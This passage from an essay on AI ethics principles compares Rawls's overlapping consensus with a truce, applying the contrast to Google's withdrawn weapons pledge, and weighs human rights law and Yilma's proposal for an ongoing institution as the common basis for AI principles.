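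The drafters could have looked for such cases in advance and decided whether users may waive the notice. That would have made the rule more stable, but the church might then have refused to sign. An agreement is easier to reach if it doesn't give reasons for its rules, but the people who interpret it later then have more to decide.

Motives matter as well as reasons. John Rawls distinguished an *overlapping consensus* from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits them. His example of a truce is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, when Catholics and Protestants each believed that a ruler should enforce the true faith. Either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the arrangement for its own moral reasons, so the agreement survives a shift in power.

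Google's promise about weapons looks more like a truce. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, the company published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025, partly citing international competition in AI. Google's leaders may have changed their minds, so the removal doesn't prove that the original promise was tactical. But it fits Mittelstadt's warning that a threat to a company's reputation restrains the company only while the public is paying attention.

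One can apply Rawls's distinction to a common list by asking what each party would do if it no longer feared the others. A company that would keep explaining its decisions even if it faced no legal requirement or risk of bad publicity is part of a consensus on transparency. If a company would stop explaining them, a regulator is more useful than a better-worded principle.

Maritain expected people who agreed on a list of rights to still disagree about how those rights should limit each other, because that depends on which value they put highest. The history of the declaration supports him. No state voted against it in 1948, though eight abstained. Governments then took until 1966 to turn it into treaties, and wrote two of them, partly because they disagreed about whether rights to work and health should have the same status as rights to free speech and a fair trial. The treaties took effect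 in 1976. The agreement has lasted, but with the help of courts and committees that interpret it.

### Human rights as the common base

Since those courts and committees already exist, governments could use human rights as the common list and stop writing new ones. The Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026 takes a step in this direction. Yilma, who favours tying AI principles to established law, argues that human rights bring a shared vocabulary and more authority than a profession's own aspirations. A right also places a duty on someone else. If a woman has a right to privacy, somebody must respect it, while the principle "AI should respect privacy" leaves open who must do so.

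Courts can also adapt old rights to new technology. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, which the drafters of the 1949 constitution could not have had in mind. A company's principles can't change in this way unless the company chooses to revise them.

Yilma also says that AI guidelines seldom use the language of human rights, and names the Toronto Declaration of 2018, on discrimination by machine-learning systems, as the exception. But this language is more common than Yilma suggests, since the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all refer to human rights in their texts on AI. The bigger problem is that drafters rarely specify what a given right requires of a given system.

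International human-rights law has three weaknesses as a common base. The most serious is that it binds states, while companies build most AI. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights apply to companies but aren't binding, so a person harmed by a private system usually depends on national law. The second weakness is that the treaties are general. Yilma points out that the right to privacy in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights doesn't list the grounds on which a state may restrict it. The third is that some states haven't accepted all the treaties. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has signed but not ratified the covenant on economic and social rights.

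Human rights also leave out some of what the AI lists contain. They are a poor fit for animal well-being and cover the environment mainly through its effects on people. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which summarises responses to Floridi's work, reports that Kriebitz and Lütge treat fundamental rights and ethics as two separate traditions for regulating technology. On that view, an insurer that respected every customer's rights could still face an ethical question about solidarity. Human rights would then be a minimum, and ethics guidelines would cover the rest.

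### A continuing process instead of a finished list

Yilma mainly proposes setting up a legitimate process that keeps working on a list, rather than looking for the right one. Yilma bases this argument on a comparison with internet bills of rights, which governments, companies and campaigners began writing well before the AI lists. Many appeared after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence and its allies. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for a "magna carta" in 2014, and the resulting *Contract for the Web* came out in 2019 with nine principles. By then attention was moving to AI, and Yilma thinks the contract has since lost prominence. Brazil was an exception, because its parliament passed an internet law in 2014.

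Yilma concludes that most of these texts had little effect because no institution was responsible for them after publication. Their drafters seldom talked to each other, and each new scandal led to new documents instead of improvements to the old ones. For AI principles, an institution could clarify vague terms, work on conflicts such as the one between transparency and privacy, identify subjects that everyone had left out, and bring in countries that had no part in the early drafting. Yilma suggests that UNESCO and the OECD are well placed to lead.

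Yilma also wants AI principles to copy two good features of the internet texts. Those texts divided broad rights into specific ones, so that privacy came to include a right to use encryption, and they addressed companies directly as well as governments. Both features would help a developer, but the *Contract for the Web* also addressed companies and still failed. This suggests that the institution matters more than the drafting, although one Brazilian success among many failures is weak evidence.

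AI principles have already avoided part of what Yilma feared. They led to a law in the EU, and the OECD revised its list after five years instead of abandoning it. The Human Rights Council continues to address digital technology, and Yilma considers its work promising. But none of these bodies collects decisions about particular AI systems and uses them to improve a common text.

Yilma deliberately leaves open who would run the process and how, which are the most difficult questions. The OECD has experience, but its members are mostly wealthy countries. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, but the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is about to leave. Inviting everyone to contribute online would widen participation, but Yilma notes that this can bring in poor suggestions and favour people with good internet access and spare time.

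A modest version could start without a new organisation. Reviewers in several countries could publish their decisions on AI complaints under a few common headings, perhaps the five from Floridi and Cowls. UNESCO or the OECD could then report every two years on where the decisions differed, and countries that disagreed with the majority could record their reasons. The headings would serve as an index, a use Clouser and Gert thought principles could have. Companies would not have to follow the decisions unless a law or contract required it, and somebody would have to pay the reviewers.
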